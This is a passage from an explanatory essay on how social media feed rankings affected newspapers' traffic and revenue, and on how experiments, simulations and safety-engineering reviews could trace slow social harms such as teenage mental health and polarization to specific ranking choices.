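| 2012 | 25.3 | 4.8 | 10.4 |
| 2015 | 20.4 | 5.1 | 10.9 |
| 2019 | 12.9 | 4.5 | 11.0 |
| 2022 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 11.6 |

Annual advertising revenue fell by about $40 billion over the whole period. More than half of that drop had happened by 2009, when Facebook's advertising business was still small, and about five sixths by 2017, before Facebook's best-known change to its ranking. The recession of 2008 explains some of the early fall, but revenue didn't return when the economy recovered.

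Referral traffic most directly affects newspapers' online advertising revenue, which hardly changed. It was roughly $5 billion a year both while Facebook was sending newspapers' websites more and more readers and after it had started sending fewer. Nearly all the revenue newspapers lost was from print. But online advertising as a whole grew enormously in these years, so a steady $5 billion was a shrinking share, and newspapers might have kept up better if Facebook had treated them more favorably.

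### Craigslist had no ranked feed

Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, started in San Francisco in 1995 and began spreading to other American cities in 2000. Most of its advertisements are free. It carries no news and has no ranked feed, so it is a good way to see how online competition affected newspapers without a ranking algorithm. In 2000, classified advertisements brought in 40 per cent of newspapers' advertising revenue.

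Craigslist reached different counties in different years, so *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021) could compare more than 1,500 papers before and after the site arrived. After its arrival, the average paper cut about 6 per cent of its newsroom and management jobs. Papers that had employed a manager for classified advertising, and so presumably depended more on those ads, cut 14 per cent.

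The cuts fell hardest on editors who covered politics. Mentions of local members of Congress dropped by about 30 per cent, while mentions of national party leaders didn't. Some people stopped reading the papers and didn't replace them with other news sources. The classified-ads website also seems to have made American voting a little more partisan. Voters became less likely to split their votes between the parties, and extreme candidates did better.

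Craigslist started with the big cities, so its order of arrival wasn't random. But once the economists accounted for population and the quality of local internet connections, its timing had no clear relation to the state of the local papers. A general effect of the internet also can't easily explain why papers that depended on classifieds made larger cuts.

Seamans and Zhu (2014), in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, traced how losing classified ads to Craigslist affected the rest of a newspaper's business. A newspaper with profitable classifieds has a reason to sell copies cheaply, because each extra reader makes its classified pages more valuable. That reason weakened when Craigslist took the classifieds. According to NYU Stern, the affected newspapers raised subscription prices by 3.3 per cent, lost 4.4 per cent of their circulation, and charged less for other advertising.

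The Week's *Craigslist took nearly $1 billion a year away from dying newspapers* reports Seamans and Zhu's estimate that Craigslist saved people who placed classified advertisements $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. Newspapers took in about $376 billion from advertising over those eight years, so Craigslist accounts for little more than 1 per cent of that revenue. Many other websites were competing for the rest.

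Unlike Craigslist, Facebook sells advertising space beside posts, so a ranking that keeps people reading longer gives it more space to sell. If Facebook had shown posts in chronological order, it would probably have earned less from advertisers. But they could have spent the difference on Google or other sites, so little of it would likely have stayed in print.

### Readers who came through Facebook

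*The New York Times* appointed its first social media editor in May 2009, according to Shen's *Platforms as Editors* (2025). Other newsrooms followed, and by 2015 Facebook had passed Google as the largest source of referral traffic to publishers, according to Digiday's *‘A watershed moment’*. Slate's *The Great Facebook Crash* (2018) reports that almost a third of the site's traffic came from Facebook at one point.

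Around 2015 Facebook also encouraged publishers to make more video, and gave them figures that exaggerated how much of it people watched. Publishers hired video producers and laid off other staff, then found that the audience was smaller than the figures had suggested. They had little other data to rely on, because Facebook both ranked their videos and counted the viewers.

Facebook foresaw that its "meaningful social interactions" change could harm publishers. In the company's announcement of the change on January 11, 2018, Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, warned publishers that their referral traffic might fall and that posts people didn't comment on would suffer most.

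Reports of how much traffic publishers lost from Facebook vary widely. Gruen and Townes (2018), in *Facebook Friends?*, describe LittleThings, a site of cheerful stories for women, which closed at the end of February after its unpaid traffic from Facebook fell by 75 per cent. By June, Slate was getting less than a fifth as many visitors from Facebook as a year earlier. *Facebook's biggest losers*, by Parse.ly, a firm that measures traffic for publishers, puts the fall at more than half in under a year. But when Gruen and Townes compared the three months before and after the change at eight nonprofit news organizations, they found that visitors from social media fell at six and rose at two, while total visitors fell at only one.

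Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, used a better comparison. Between August 2017 and March 2018, they counted visits to 136 news sites from Facebook and from Twitter, which hadn't changed its ranking. After Facebook changed its ranking in January, visits from Facebook fell by about 4 per cent relative to visits from Twitter, which could easily be chance. But the margin of error includes a fall of up to 19 per cent, and the data end two months after the change.

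Chiou and Tucker found more sign of an effect from a change that got much less attention. In December 2017 Facebook demoted "engagement bait", posts that beg for likes and shares, and referrals dropped by 14 per cent, mostly at newer sites. Even this evidence is shaky, because a similar test on October and November, before either change, showed a drop of about 20 per cent, although that wasn't statistically significant either.

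The most likely explanation is that Facebook had been sending publishers fewer readers for some time, and that people blamed the January 2018 change because Facebook had announced it. Slate's traffic from Facebook had been falling since January 2017. Facebook also told Slate that some of its loss came from a new rule against paying celebrities' pages to share articles, as Slate had been doing. An outside observer can't tell how much of Slate's decline came from the new ranking weights.

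### What kind of story paid

BuzzFeed's 2018 complaint to Facebook suggested that publishers also changed what they wrote. Callum Shaw found that one update to Facebook's algorithm increased engagement with divisive news articles, especially those from less reliable outlets, though this finding relies on a language model's estimates of how divisive each article was.

To look for the effect in headlines, Shen matched the print and online headlines of the same articles at 11 American newspapers. He scored each headline's political slant by whether Democrats or Republicans in Congress used its phrases more. On July 19, 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show less political content. Over the next three weeks, the gap in slant between online and print headlines shrank by about two fifths for a given amount of slant in print. Posts got about a quarter fewer views, but the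 people who saw them were as likely to engage as before, so readers' tastes don't seem to have changed.

This is some of the best evidence that publishers write for the ranker, but it is weaker evidence that the ranker makes news more partisan. In one of Shen's examples, a headline about Republicans' plan to "repeal the Affordable Care Act" scores as strongly left-leaning, while one about "dismantling the Care Act" scores as neutral. Few readers would agree with those scores. Shen also finds that online headlines followed the print ones more closely after the announcement, so the stories with the most slanted print headlines became more slanted online relative to the rest. He estimates from a model that changing the algorithm could remove about 90 per cent of the extra slant online, but that figure depends on the model's assumptions about what editors want.

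### Facebook loses interest in news

Facebook began cutting back political and news posts in stages in 2021. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, analysed more than five million posts by 40 national news organizations. Reactions to these posts fell by about 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, although the organizations posted as often as before. Over the same period, reactions to the pages of shops, restaurants and sports leagues rose. When Meta reversed the policy in January 2025, reactions to news posts nearly doubled, but the best-quality outlets did not gain.

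Talaga and colleagues report that visitor numbers at some of these organizations' websites stayed fairly stable, so the 78 per cent fall in reactions should not be read as an equal fall in readers. By contrast, Barthel reports that average monthly visitors to the 50 largest newspapers fell by 36 per cent between the end of 2020 and the end of 2022. But the end of 2020 was an unusually busy time for news, with an election and a pandemic, and neither count shows how the missing visitors used to arrive.

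Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) gives more recent, direct measurements of referrals, using data from Chartbeat, an analytics firm that tracks more than 2,500 news sites. By November 2025, referrals from Facebook were 43 per cent lower than in May 2023. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that they rose 9 per cent in the final year of that period, so they must have been about 48 per cent lower in November 2024.

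By then publishers had a larger problem, the loss of search traffic. Referrals from Google search fell by a third in the year to November 2025, after Google began answering many questions itself with AI summaries, though nobody knows how much of the fall these caused. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that search referrals fell over two years by 60 per cent at small publishers and 22 per cent at large ones. ChatGPT supplied only 0.02 per cent of all referrals. Daily print circulation at 25 of the largest American papers was also down, by 12.5 per cent in the latest count, according to Brooker's *US newspaper circulations 2025* (2026).

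### Canada without news

In June 2023 Canada passed the Online News Act, which requires the largest platforms to compensate news organizations. Google agreed to pay $100 million a year into a fund (Marketplace, 2025). Meta instead blocked all news on Facebook and Instagram for people in Canada, finishing by August 9. For a publisher, this is the most extreme ranking change possible, because its posts no longer appear in the feed.

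The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) compared the same early-summer weeks in 2023 and 2024. By 2024, Canadian outlets had lost 85 per cent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. They gained very little elsewhere, so their engagement across five social platforms fell by 43 per cent. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 had stopped posting on any platform.

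Those 212 outlets hadn't necessarily closed. A weekly paper that gives up on social media may go on printing, and likes and comments aren't revenue. The researchers had no figures for visits or revenue, and there is little other evidence besides what publishers have told journalists. One in Kelowna, British Columbia, told rdnewsNOW that the company had lost 70 per cent of its audience and half its revenue. If that were typical, it would be a disaster for local news, but reporters are more likely to call a publisher who has lost half its revenue than one who has noticed no difference.

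A year later, only 22 per cent of Canadians knew about the block, and the researchers found no sign that people had switched to news on other platforms. In Facebook groups about Canadian politics, people replaced links with screenshots of articles, which tripled in number and drew as much engagement as the links once had. Group members could still read the headline and perhaps a few paragraphs, but they couldn't click through to the newspaper's site.

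### Did the platforms take the money or send free readers?

Canada's law reflects the view that platforms took revenue that journalism had earned. Meta answers that it gave news sites valuable traffic for free, and Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, repeats that argument in opposing a similar bill in California. Defenders of the platforms can add that newspapers bundled classifieds, sport, weather and reporting, and that the bundle would have broken up anyway.

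The timing supports the platforms' case, since most print advertising had left newspapers before Facebook had much effect on anyone's revenue. Craigslist took classifieds without showing its users any news, and Shirky pointed out that advertisers had never meant to pay for reporting. If news had been earning Meta a great deal, Facebook would probably also have suffered in Canada after Meta blocked news there, but its political groups stayed as active as before.

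News still appeared on Facebook in Canada, though, because users posted screenshots of it. Even where links are allowed, people can read a headline in the feed without visiting the newspaper's site. Shen cites a study by Sundar and colleagues in which people shared about 75 per cent of news links on Facebook without clicking on them. So the complaint that Meta gets value from journalism it doesn't pay for has some merit, but that value looks small beside the $40 billion.

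The traffic was also not really "free", since publishers paid for social media editors and video crews and wrote headlines to suit Facebook. The Reuters Institute's *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change* draws on interviews at 12 European newspapers and broadcasters. Many were frustrated by low earnings and constant changes to the algorithm but still put most of their social media effort into Facebook. If the traffic was as valuable as Meta maintains, taking it away did harm.

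A rough calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose Facebook supplied a third of the visits to every newspaper's website in 2017, as it once did at Slate, and then withdrew four fifths of them. Newspapers earned about $5.1 billion from online advertising that year. If every visit earned the same, they would have lost

5.1 × ⅓ × ⅘ ≈ $1.4 billion a year,

or between 3 and 4 per cent of the fall in advertising since 2005. That is probably too high for newspapers, since Slate depended on Facebook unusually heavily and newspapers' online advertising actually fell by only about $0.6 billion over the next two years. It leaves out subscriptions that began with a link on Facebook. It also leaves out publishers that never had a print edition, such as LittleThings, for which a change in ranking could be fatal.

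### A hazard, or ordinary competition?

The 2009 engineer's table described the hazard for news in two parts. Newspapers depend on the feed for readers, and advertisers can reach the same readers there without paying a newspaper. The second part is just competition and doesn't count as a hazard, because Facebook has to sell advertising to stay in business, and an analyst who objected to that would have been objecting to the company itself.

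Dependence on a feed is harder to classify. A bakery that sells most of its bread to one supermarket runs the same risk, but it can look for other customers, and few people would expect the supermarket's safety engineers to worry about it. Dependence on a feed still fits the definition of a hazard, because it leads to a loss under a particular condition, an abrupt change in the ranking weights, which the company's own engineers control.

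Chiou and Tucker describe a plan in Australia to make platforms give publishers 28 days' notice of any change likely to affect their referral traffic, which is the sort of constraint that STPA produces. The rule might not have helped much in 2018. Facebook announced its change that year 18 days before putting it into effect, so LittleThings would have had only ten more days to find new readers.

The analyst would also have had to decide whose loss to prevent. Some publishers got their traffic from engagement bait, and Chiou and Tucker found that people logged off Facebook less, relative to Twitter, after Facebook demoted such bait. A rule that protected every publisher's traffic would have protected the bait too. The best reason to treat newspapers differently from bakeries is that a town's voters lose something when its paper stops covering their representatives, even if they never read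 it. An analyst could reasonably have listed that loss in 2009, but Craigslist was already causing it in places where no feed had changed.

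## Can a slow social harm be traced to a particular ranking choice?

Local reporting, teenagers' mental health and Americans' goodwill toward the other party all declined while a great deal else was changing. To blame a ranking choice for part of any of these declines, a researcher has to show that the choice changed what people saw, that this changed how readers and writers behaved, and that their behaviour contributed to the decline over the years.

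The early effects of a ranking change are fairly easy to trace. A company can compare two versions of a feed in an afternoon, and outside researchers made a similar comparison with 806 Twitter users. Readers' clicks and comments change within days. Writers may take months to work out what a new ranking rewards, and the social outcome may take years, by which time a pandemic or an election has also affected it.

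Effects also tend to shrink along a causal chain. Suppose a heavier weight on comments raises hostility in people's feeds by 0.5 SD, and each SD of hostility cools their feelings toward the other party by 0.1 SD. The weight then cools their feelings by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 SD, which is hard to detect even though both links are real. The multiplication also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as a party that learns from Facebook to write nastier leaflets.

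### One person quitting, or everyone joining

For mental health, most of the evidence on the last link comes from experiments in which people cut their use. The social scientist Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that these experiments test a different claim from the one in dispute. Critics of social media blame the decline in teenagers' mental health on nearly all teenagers joining and staying for years. In a typical experiment, researchers ask individual users who joined long ago to quit for one to three weeks.

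Leaving a platform may not reverse the effects of joining it. Felton imagines Alice, who joined young and came to habitually compare herself with influencers. Three weeks away may do little to break the habit, whereas Bill, who has never had an account, might pick it up within three weeks of joining. The asymmetry found on X, where switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the effect of switching it on, is a real example.

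There is little direct evidence on the effects of joining social media. A survey of 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 found more anxiety and depression among those who had started using social media younger, and a weaker link with having an account, according to ETV Bharat's *Delaying Children's First Use Of Social Media May Protect Their Mental Health* (2026). But children who start younger may also have less supervision or more trouble at home, so the survey can't show that starting early caused the anxiety and depression.

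The benefit of a break from social media may grow or fade as the break gets longer. Three years off might help Alice far more than three weeks, or she might enjoy the novelty for a month and then feel as she did before.

Felton focuses mostly on scale. He compares a teenager who quits social media alone with the one person who gives up smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers. The lungs of the person who quit smoking would benefit much more if everybody stopped. He adds that he isn't suggesting social media is as harmful as tobacco.

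The local effect of one teenager quitting and the global effect of all of them quitting are easier to tell apart in symbols. Let *Y*ᵢ(*a*, *b*) be teenager *i*'s depression score, where *a* is 1 if she quits and 0 if she doesn't, and *b* is 1 if everybody else quits and 0 if nobody else does. Statisticians call these scores potential outcomes, because any of them could happen but only one does. Averaged over all teenagers,

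local effect = average of [*Y*ᵢ(1, 0) − *Y*ᵢ(0, 0)]

global effect = average of [*Y*ᵢ(1, 1) − *Y*ᵢ(0, 0)].

Suppose a girl's own use of social media costs her 0.1 SD in extra symptoms, and her classmates' use costs her another 0.3. Her extra symptoms in each situation would be:

| | Classmates carry on | Classmates quit |
|---|---|---|
| She carries on | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| She quits | 0.3 | 0 |

She recovers 0.1 if she quits alone and 0.4 if everyone quits. An experiment on individuals would measure only the 0.1, and a reader might conclude that social media does a quarter of the harm it really does. A survey comparing users with non-users in the same class would understate the harm in the same way.

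Felton suggests several ways classmates' use of social media could still affect a girl who has quit. Friends may show posts to her on their phones, or become gloomier themselves and make her gloomier too. They may make plans in an app she no longer has. Institutions may also adapt. If bad news gets shared more than good news, news outlets may publish more of it, and she may then read it in the newspaper.

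This shows only that a large global effect is possible. The 0.3 is invented, and the true figure could be zero, or even negative if friends who enjoy being online are better company. Felton argues that small results from experiments on individuals do little to weaken the case against social media, though he doesn't endorse that case as a whole. His argument seems right, but if small effects can't count against the critics' theory, the critics need other evidence to support it.

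A trial in Indonesia offers a little evidence. Princeton University and the polling firm SMRC recruited 1,502 adults in 30 provincial capitals. They asked 399 people to give up social media for a month on their own and 701 to do so with the other adults in their household, while 402 carried on as usual. SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026) reports that, on a well-being scale from 0 to 100, people who quit alone gained 0.8 points relative to those who carried on, and people who quit with their household gained 1.6.

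Only the household group's overall gain was statistically significant, but that group was much larger, which makes significance easier to reach. SMRC reports no direct test between the two groups, and the people who quit alone did slightly better on depression. However, Felton notes that only about a third of the other household members stayed off, so a household that quit completely might gain more. Parents and siblings are also a poor stand-in for a teenager's classmates.

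In May 2026 about 300 British families tried a month of social media restrictions for the government, and many of the teenagers said in interviews that they felt cut off from friends and plans, according to LBC's *Teens without social media are less stressed and better rested*. The researchers thought limits were more likely to last as a shared norm than as a rule for one child. The participants were volunteers describing their own experience, so the study can't measure how large the difference is.

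Even a perfect experiment wouldn't show how much of the past decline social media caused. Felton explains why with the example of an operation that raises the survival rate from 60 to 80 per cent. A trial can establish that increase, but it can't identify which survivors owe their lives to the operation. If the operation never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, 20 of every 80 survivors owe their lives to it. The equivalent assumption for social media is that it improves nobody's mental health, which is almost certainly false.

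A harm can also require two causes at once. If a feed harms teenagers only when they use it on a phone in bed, removing either the feed or the phone would prevent all of the harm. Each accounts for all of the harm in that sense, so there is no good answer to what percentage is due to the ranking.

### How many people it takes

The rule that an experiment needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each group comes from a short calculation. If each group has *n* people, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) SD, which is the typical error due to chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces that only 5 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing this test (80 per cent power), the true effect *d* has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. So

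*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*), which gives *n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

Much of the chance error arises because some people are gloomier than others. Researchers can adjust for this by measuring everyone's mood before the experiment. If the earlier and later scores have a correlation of *r*, the number of people required is multiplied by (1 − *r*²), so a correlation of 0.7 cuts it by about half.

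| True effect | People per group | With a baseline score, *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 200 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 3,200 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 8,900 |

Adjusting for baseline scores helps least with slow harms. A girl's mood at 12 predicts her mood six weeks later much better than it predicts her mood at 17. If the correlation between mood at 12 and mood at 17 is 0.3, the adjustment reduces the required sample size by only 9 per cent.

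In the largest experiments, Allcott, Stroud, Tucker and their co-authors (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, and compared them with people who left for only the first week. Staying off Facebook for the full six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041. The two experiments together had 35,442 participants, according to Business Standard.

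An experiment with 400 people per group and no baseline scores would have missed an effect the size of the one from giving up Instagram about nine times in ten. To count as significant, its estimate would have had to be at least 0.14 SD, more than three times the true figure. The same small effect can therefore produce mostly null results and a few alarming ones across a collection of small studies. Changing the order of posts would probably have a smaller effect than giving up the whole platform.

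### Writers who adapt and weights that change

Companies usually test a ranking by giving it to some users and not others. This method is bad at measuring how the ranking changes what people write, because a page owner writes the same post for all her followers, whichever ranking they have.

Suppose 10 of every 100 posts in people's feeds are hostile. The company tries a new ranking that rewards comments. In a trial on 1 per cent of users, the number rises to 12, and the company accepts the increase. Few writers notice the change, because 99 per cent of their readers still have the old ranking. When the company launches the new ranking for everyone, writers learn that hostile posts reach more people and write more of them, and a year later the number has risen to 18.

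The company might not have found the problem with a bigger test either. If half of all users had the new ranking, writers would have had a reason to adapt, but their nastier posts would have reached both halves. After a year, users might see 15 hostile posts under the old ranking and 18 under the new one. The company would measure a difference of 3, when the real increase since the start was 8, because the adaptation had affected both groups. The small test missed this effect because writers hadn't adapted yet.

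During a long study, the company's engineers keep changing the ranking. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction from five to zero in three years and made 63 temporary changes around a single election. A study spanning those years would have covered a series of different rankings.

Felton makes a similar point about social media in general, which people use in many ways and which has changed over time. A study therefore estimates an average of the effects of the different versions, in which the most common versions count most. Suppose a feed does 0.10 SD of harm in the first year of a study, and 0.02 in each of the next two years after engineers change the weights. The average is just under 0.05, which is not the effect of either ranking and would mislead anyone deciding which weights to keep. A company could largely avoid this by keeping a dated record of its weights and giving it to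 the researchers.

### Rankings in miniature

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) studies the whole loop by building a small version of it. It uses lists of ten news articles on the same event, from sources ranging from far left to far right. Each person clicks on one article and may then like or share it, and the list is re-sorted by popularity before the next person arrives.

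Two settings, *η* and *λ*, control the sorting. A click adds one point to an article's popularity, and a like or share adds another *η* points. The degree of personalization is *λ*. The software keeps separate rankings for the left, the centre and the right, and each click counts in full for the reader's own group but only (1 − *λ*) as much for the others. At *λ* = 0 everyone sees the same list, and at *λ* = 1 the other two groups have no effect on a group's list.

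The researchers first observed how 432 Americans used lists of articles in random order. Moving an article up one place made people about 9 per cent more likely to click on it, so they were roughly twice as likely to click on the top article as on the bottom one. People preferred articles from their own side. About half of those with extreme views liked or shared what they had read, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of everyone else.

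These habits are enough to create a feedback loop. Readers with extreme views give most of the extra points, so the articles they like rise in the ranking, and moderate readers on the same side then see those articles first and click on them more. In simulations, raising either setting made clicks more extreme and pushed left and right further apart. Personalization had the stronger effect.

D'Ignazi and colleagues then ran the loop with 1,534 people, comparing a ranking with no personalization and no reward for likes (*λ* = 0, *η* = 0) with one that had the maximum of both (*λ* = 1, *η* = 100). They used 24 separate lists, each shaped by about 250 readers. Under the ranking with maximum personalization and reward for likes, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20 per cent more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones.

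Because each list is self-contained, the experiment captures how other readers' behaviour affects what a person sees, which ordinary tests miss. But it has limits as evidence about Facebook. The researchers changed both settings together, so only the simulations separate their effects. Counting a like as 100 clicks is an extreme setting. The articles were fixed, so writers could not adapt to the ranking. The experiment also measured clicks, which may not change what anyone believes.

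Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, reached a conclusion that seems to suggest the opposite. They created 500 artificial users by giving the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions based on real American survey respondents. The users could post, repost and follow each other. After 10,000 steps, about 92 per cent of follows were between users in the same political camp. A tenth of the users had at least three quarters of the followers, and users with more partisan views had slightly more influence.

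Half of each user's timeline consisted of popular posts by people they didn't follow, so Larooij and Törnberg aren't quite right to describe this as happening without a recommendation algorithm. A variant that showed those posts in chronological order is the better test. In that variant, followers were spread much more evenly, and the most popular user had 56 followers instead of about 203. But users still sorted themselves by party, and the link between partisanship and influence got stronger.

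The two results are compatible. Rewarding likes and personalizing lists can make people's reading more extreme, and people can also divide themselves without any rewards. If both are true, the fact that a platform's users are divided is very weak evidence that its ranking divided them.

Simulations can show that a mechanism could work and explore situations that nobody could test on real people. They are much weaker at estimating how large an effect is. Larooij and Törnberg warn that their artificial users may carry biases from the language model and are hard to check against real behaviour. Language models learn partly from text written by people on social media, so artificial users might sort themselves by party because their model was trained on many arguments between people already divided that way.

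Simulated users are a sensible way to help decide which experiments to fund. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulates 13,835 users and tests three ways of getting them to engage with verified news. Moving the news up the feed worked better than adding more of it or attaching a celebrity's name. The researchers compared only one of the three, adding news, with a study of real people, and the effects went in the same direction. That's encouraging for a cheap first test, but engagement with news within a few simulation steps is much easier to predict than a teenager's mood in three years.

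### Designs that would trace harm better

Better experiments are possible, though each leaves something out.

| Design | Effect of peers' use | Years of exposure | Writers' adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, a few weeks | No | No | No |
| Whole schools | Mostly | Only if it lasts years | No |
| Whole regions or countries | Yes | Only if it lasts years | Largely |
| Long-term control group | No | Yes | No |
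| Staggered launch by region | Yes | Until the last region starts | Partly |

Researchers in Bradford are already randomizing 30 to 36 entire year groups, with a target of 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15, according to the registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026). Half the year groups get an app that limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. The other half get the same app without the limits. The trial lasts six weeks, and its main outcome is anxiety. By mid-October 2026, 4,000 pupils had joined but there were no results yet, according to Arab48's Arabic-language report *تجربة بريطانية تختبر أثر تقليل التواصل الاجتماعي في قلق المراهقين* (2026).

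Assigning whole year groups makes the trial less precise than assigning pupils individually, because pupils in the same year share teachers, exams and quarrels, so their moods tend to rise and fall together. If 2 per cent of the variation in anxiety lies between year groups, a year group of 140 pupils provides only about as much information as 37 unrelated pupils. The 4,500 pupils would then be equivalent to roughly 1,200, and the trial could detect an effect of about 0.16 SD, or a somewhat smaller one if the analysis adjusted for baseline scores. That may be enough to detect the effect of a strict limit on use.

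The trial is too small to detect a change in ranking that shifted anxiety by 0.05 SD. That would take about 47,000 pupils, before any reduction from using baseline scores. Born in Bradford, the research programme that runs the trial, lists a grant of £1.2 million, or about £270 per pupil. At the same rate, the larger trial would cost nearly £13 million, and a platform would still have to agree to change the feeds.

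The ethical problems are manageable in a school but not trivial. The Bradford registry entry lists risks including loss of social support and bullying of pupils who miss social events, and an ethics committee had to approve the plan. Friends in different year groups may be under different rules, which would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of restricting everyone.

Randomizing whole countries would come closest to measuring the global effect, because newspapers and political parties would adapt to the new ranking too. But there aren't many countries, and with ten in each group, the formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 1.25 times the standard deviation between countries. If changes in affective polarization over a decade have a standard deviation of 5 degrees between countries, a ranking would have to shift polarization by more than 6 degrees for the experiment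 to detect it. Randomizing several hundred towns would be more precise but would miss much of the adaptation by national newspapers and parties.

Nobody can get consent from every resident of a town, and the anger over Facebook's 2012 experiment would discourage any company from experimenting on a whole town. Oddly, the company can give the same ranking to the entire country without asking anyone, as long as it doesn't try to learn from it. A reasonable compromise might be to publish the plan in advance, let people opt out, and test only changes the company would otherwise be free to make.

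Australia's national social media ban is a weak test of social media's effects because most children carried on as before. The share of under-16s who used social media fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent in the three months after the ban, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban*. If quitting improved mood by as much as 0.4 SD, but only 4.4 per cent of children quit, average mood would rise by less than 0.02 SD, which an evaluation of about 4,000 children has almost no chance of detecting.

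Britain plans a larger study of its own ban, with more than 300,000 young people taking part (Manga, 2026, *UK Study to Examine Social Media Ban's Impact on Teens*). A sample that large should make chance error small. But if the ban starts everywhere on the same day, researchers will have no region without a ban to compare against, and will have to rely on differences in age or in how far children comply.

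A long-term control group is the cheapest design for a company that wants to study years of exposure. The company would keep, say, 1 per cent of users on the old ranking for three years and survey them alongside the rest. To study joining as well as quitting, it could randomly assign new accounts on the day they open, so that some 13-year-olds never have the ranked feed. The company would have to maintain an old system, give up some engagement and keep asking people how they feel. The unhappiest users may also leave the platform, in which case surveys of those who remain would understate any harm from the ranking.

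The longer such a study lasts, the harder it is to justify if harm appears. In medical trials, an independent board reviews interim results and stops the trial if one group is clearly worse off. A platform could do the same. It would also need to give the control group any new protection against bullying or blackmail, even though that makes the comparison harder to interpret.

A staggered launch is the least demanding way to test whether a ranking change causes harm. A company that intends to change its ranking everywhere could start in a random set of regions and add others each month, comparing regions that have the change with those still waiting. Facebook did something similar by accident when it opened to one college after another, which is why those years produced some of the best evidence on mental health. The company has to delay part of the launch and run two systems at once, but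 few people would object to getting a new feed in June rather than January. However, the comparison ends when the last region gets the change, so a nine-month launch will miss a harm that takes two years to appear, and a company with competitors won't want to wait that long.

Outsiders can't run most of these designs on Facebook or TikTok, because the companies control the ranking, the data and the records of what changed when. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) suggests using open networks such as Bluesky, where anyone can build a feed and researchers can change how it ranks posts. This would avoid both the artificial setting of a laboratory and the need for a company's permission. It would suit questions about what a ranking shows people and how they react. It would be less useful for studying the slowest harms, because few writers or newspapers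 would change their work to suit one research team's feed, and the 14-year-olds people worry about mostly use other platforms.

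## Would repeated review have done better than a longer forecast?

A good study of a slow harm takes years, and the feed may be gone by the time the results are published. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a general form of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still control it, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the passage.

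One response is to forecast further ahead, to gain the knowledge while the technology is still easy to control. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, preferred to extend that period by making decisions that are easy to reverse once people know more. Genus and Stirling's list of his methods includes keeping several options open, making a technology less sensitive to error, and managing how it becomes entrenched.

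Feeds are an unusual case for the dilemma, because a ranking weight is only a number in a file, and engineers change it often. The responses to that weight become harder to reverse. Publishers hire video crews, users follow activists who stay in their feeds after the algorithm is turned off, and managers get used to the revenue from long visits.

Suppose a bad ranking choice does one unit of harm a month and stays in place for five years if nobody stops it, for a total of 60 units. A company that relies on forecasts, and foresees and avoids half of its bad choices, causes an average of 30 units of harm per bad choice. Another company makes no forecasts of harm, but checks a set of warning signs every three months and takes three more months to change the ranking. Each bad choice it catches does 6 units of harm. If it catches nine in ten, the average is 11.4 units, far better than with forecasting,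 but if it catches only half, the average is 33, slightly worse.

So the case for review depends on choosing signs that would change, which takes some foresight. Facebook would have had no reason to watch what political parties wrote unless somebody had thought that parties might adapt. But the company wouldn't have needed to predict the size of the effect, which almost everybody fails to do.

### Writing down what has to stay true

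Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, describes how to choose warning signs. Every design rests on assumptions about how the system, its users and its surroundings will behave. A leading indicator is a sign that one of those assumptions has failed or is weakening, and that somebody needs to act before an accident. Leveson adapted the idea from a planning method that the research organization RAND developed for the US Army.

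The engineer starts by recording the assumptions behind her hazard analysis. A feed's designers might assume, for example, that a long visit is one the user is glad of. The engineer then plans several kinds of action, here with examples for the 14-year-old who reads past midnight:

- Shaping actions keep the assumption true. The feed stops offering schoolchildren new posts late at night.
- Hedging actions prepare for its failure. The company surveys a random sample of users each month and keeps the old weights ready to restore.
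- Signposts are foreseeable changes that trigger a planned response. When half of all visits come from phones, the team repeats the analysis, because people take phones to bed.
- Assumption checking looks for changes that nobody planned for.

A new objective for the ranking should also be a signpost, since the old assumptions were about the old objective. In PHASE, Rismani and colleagues' version of STPA for machine learning, analysts likewise repeat the steps throughout a system's life. One claimed benefit is that they can monitor and reduce new hazards as they appear.

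Leveson decides which assumptions deserve an indicator by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, not how probable the failure is. One of her reasons, which applies well to social media, is that people judge sudden, dramatic events likely because they are easy to imagine, but underrate changes that come from a slow shift in social attitudes.

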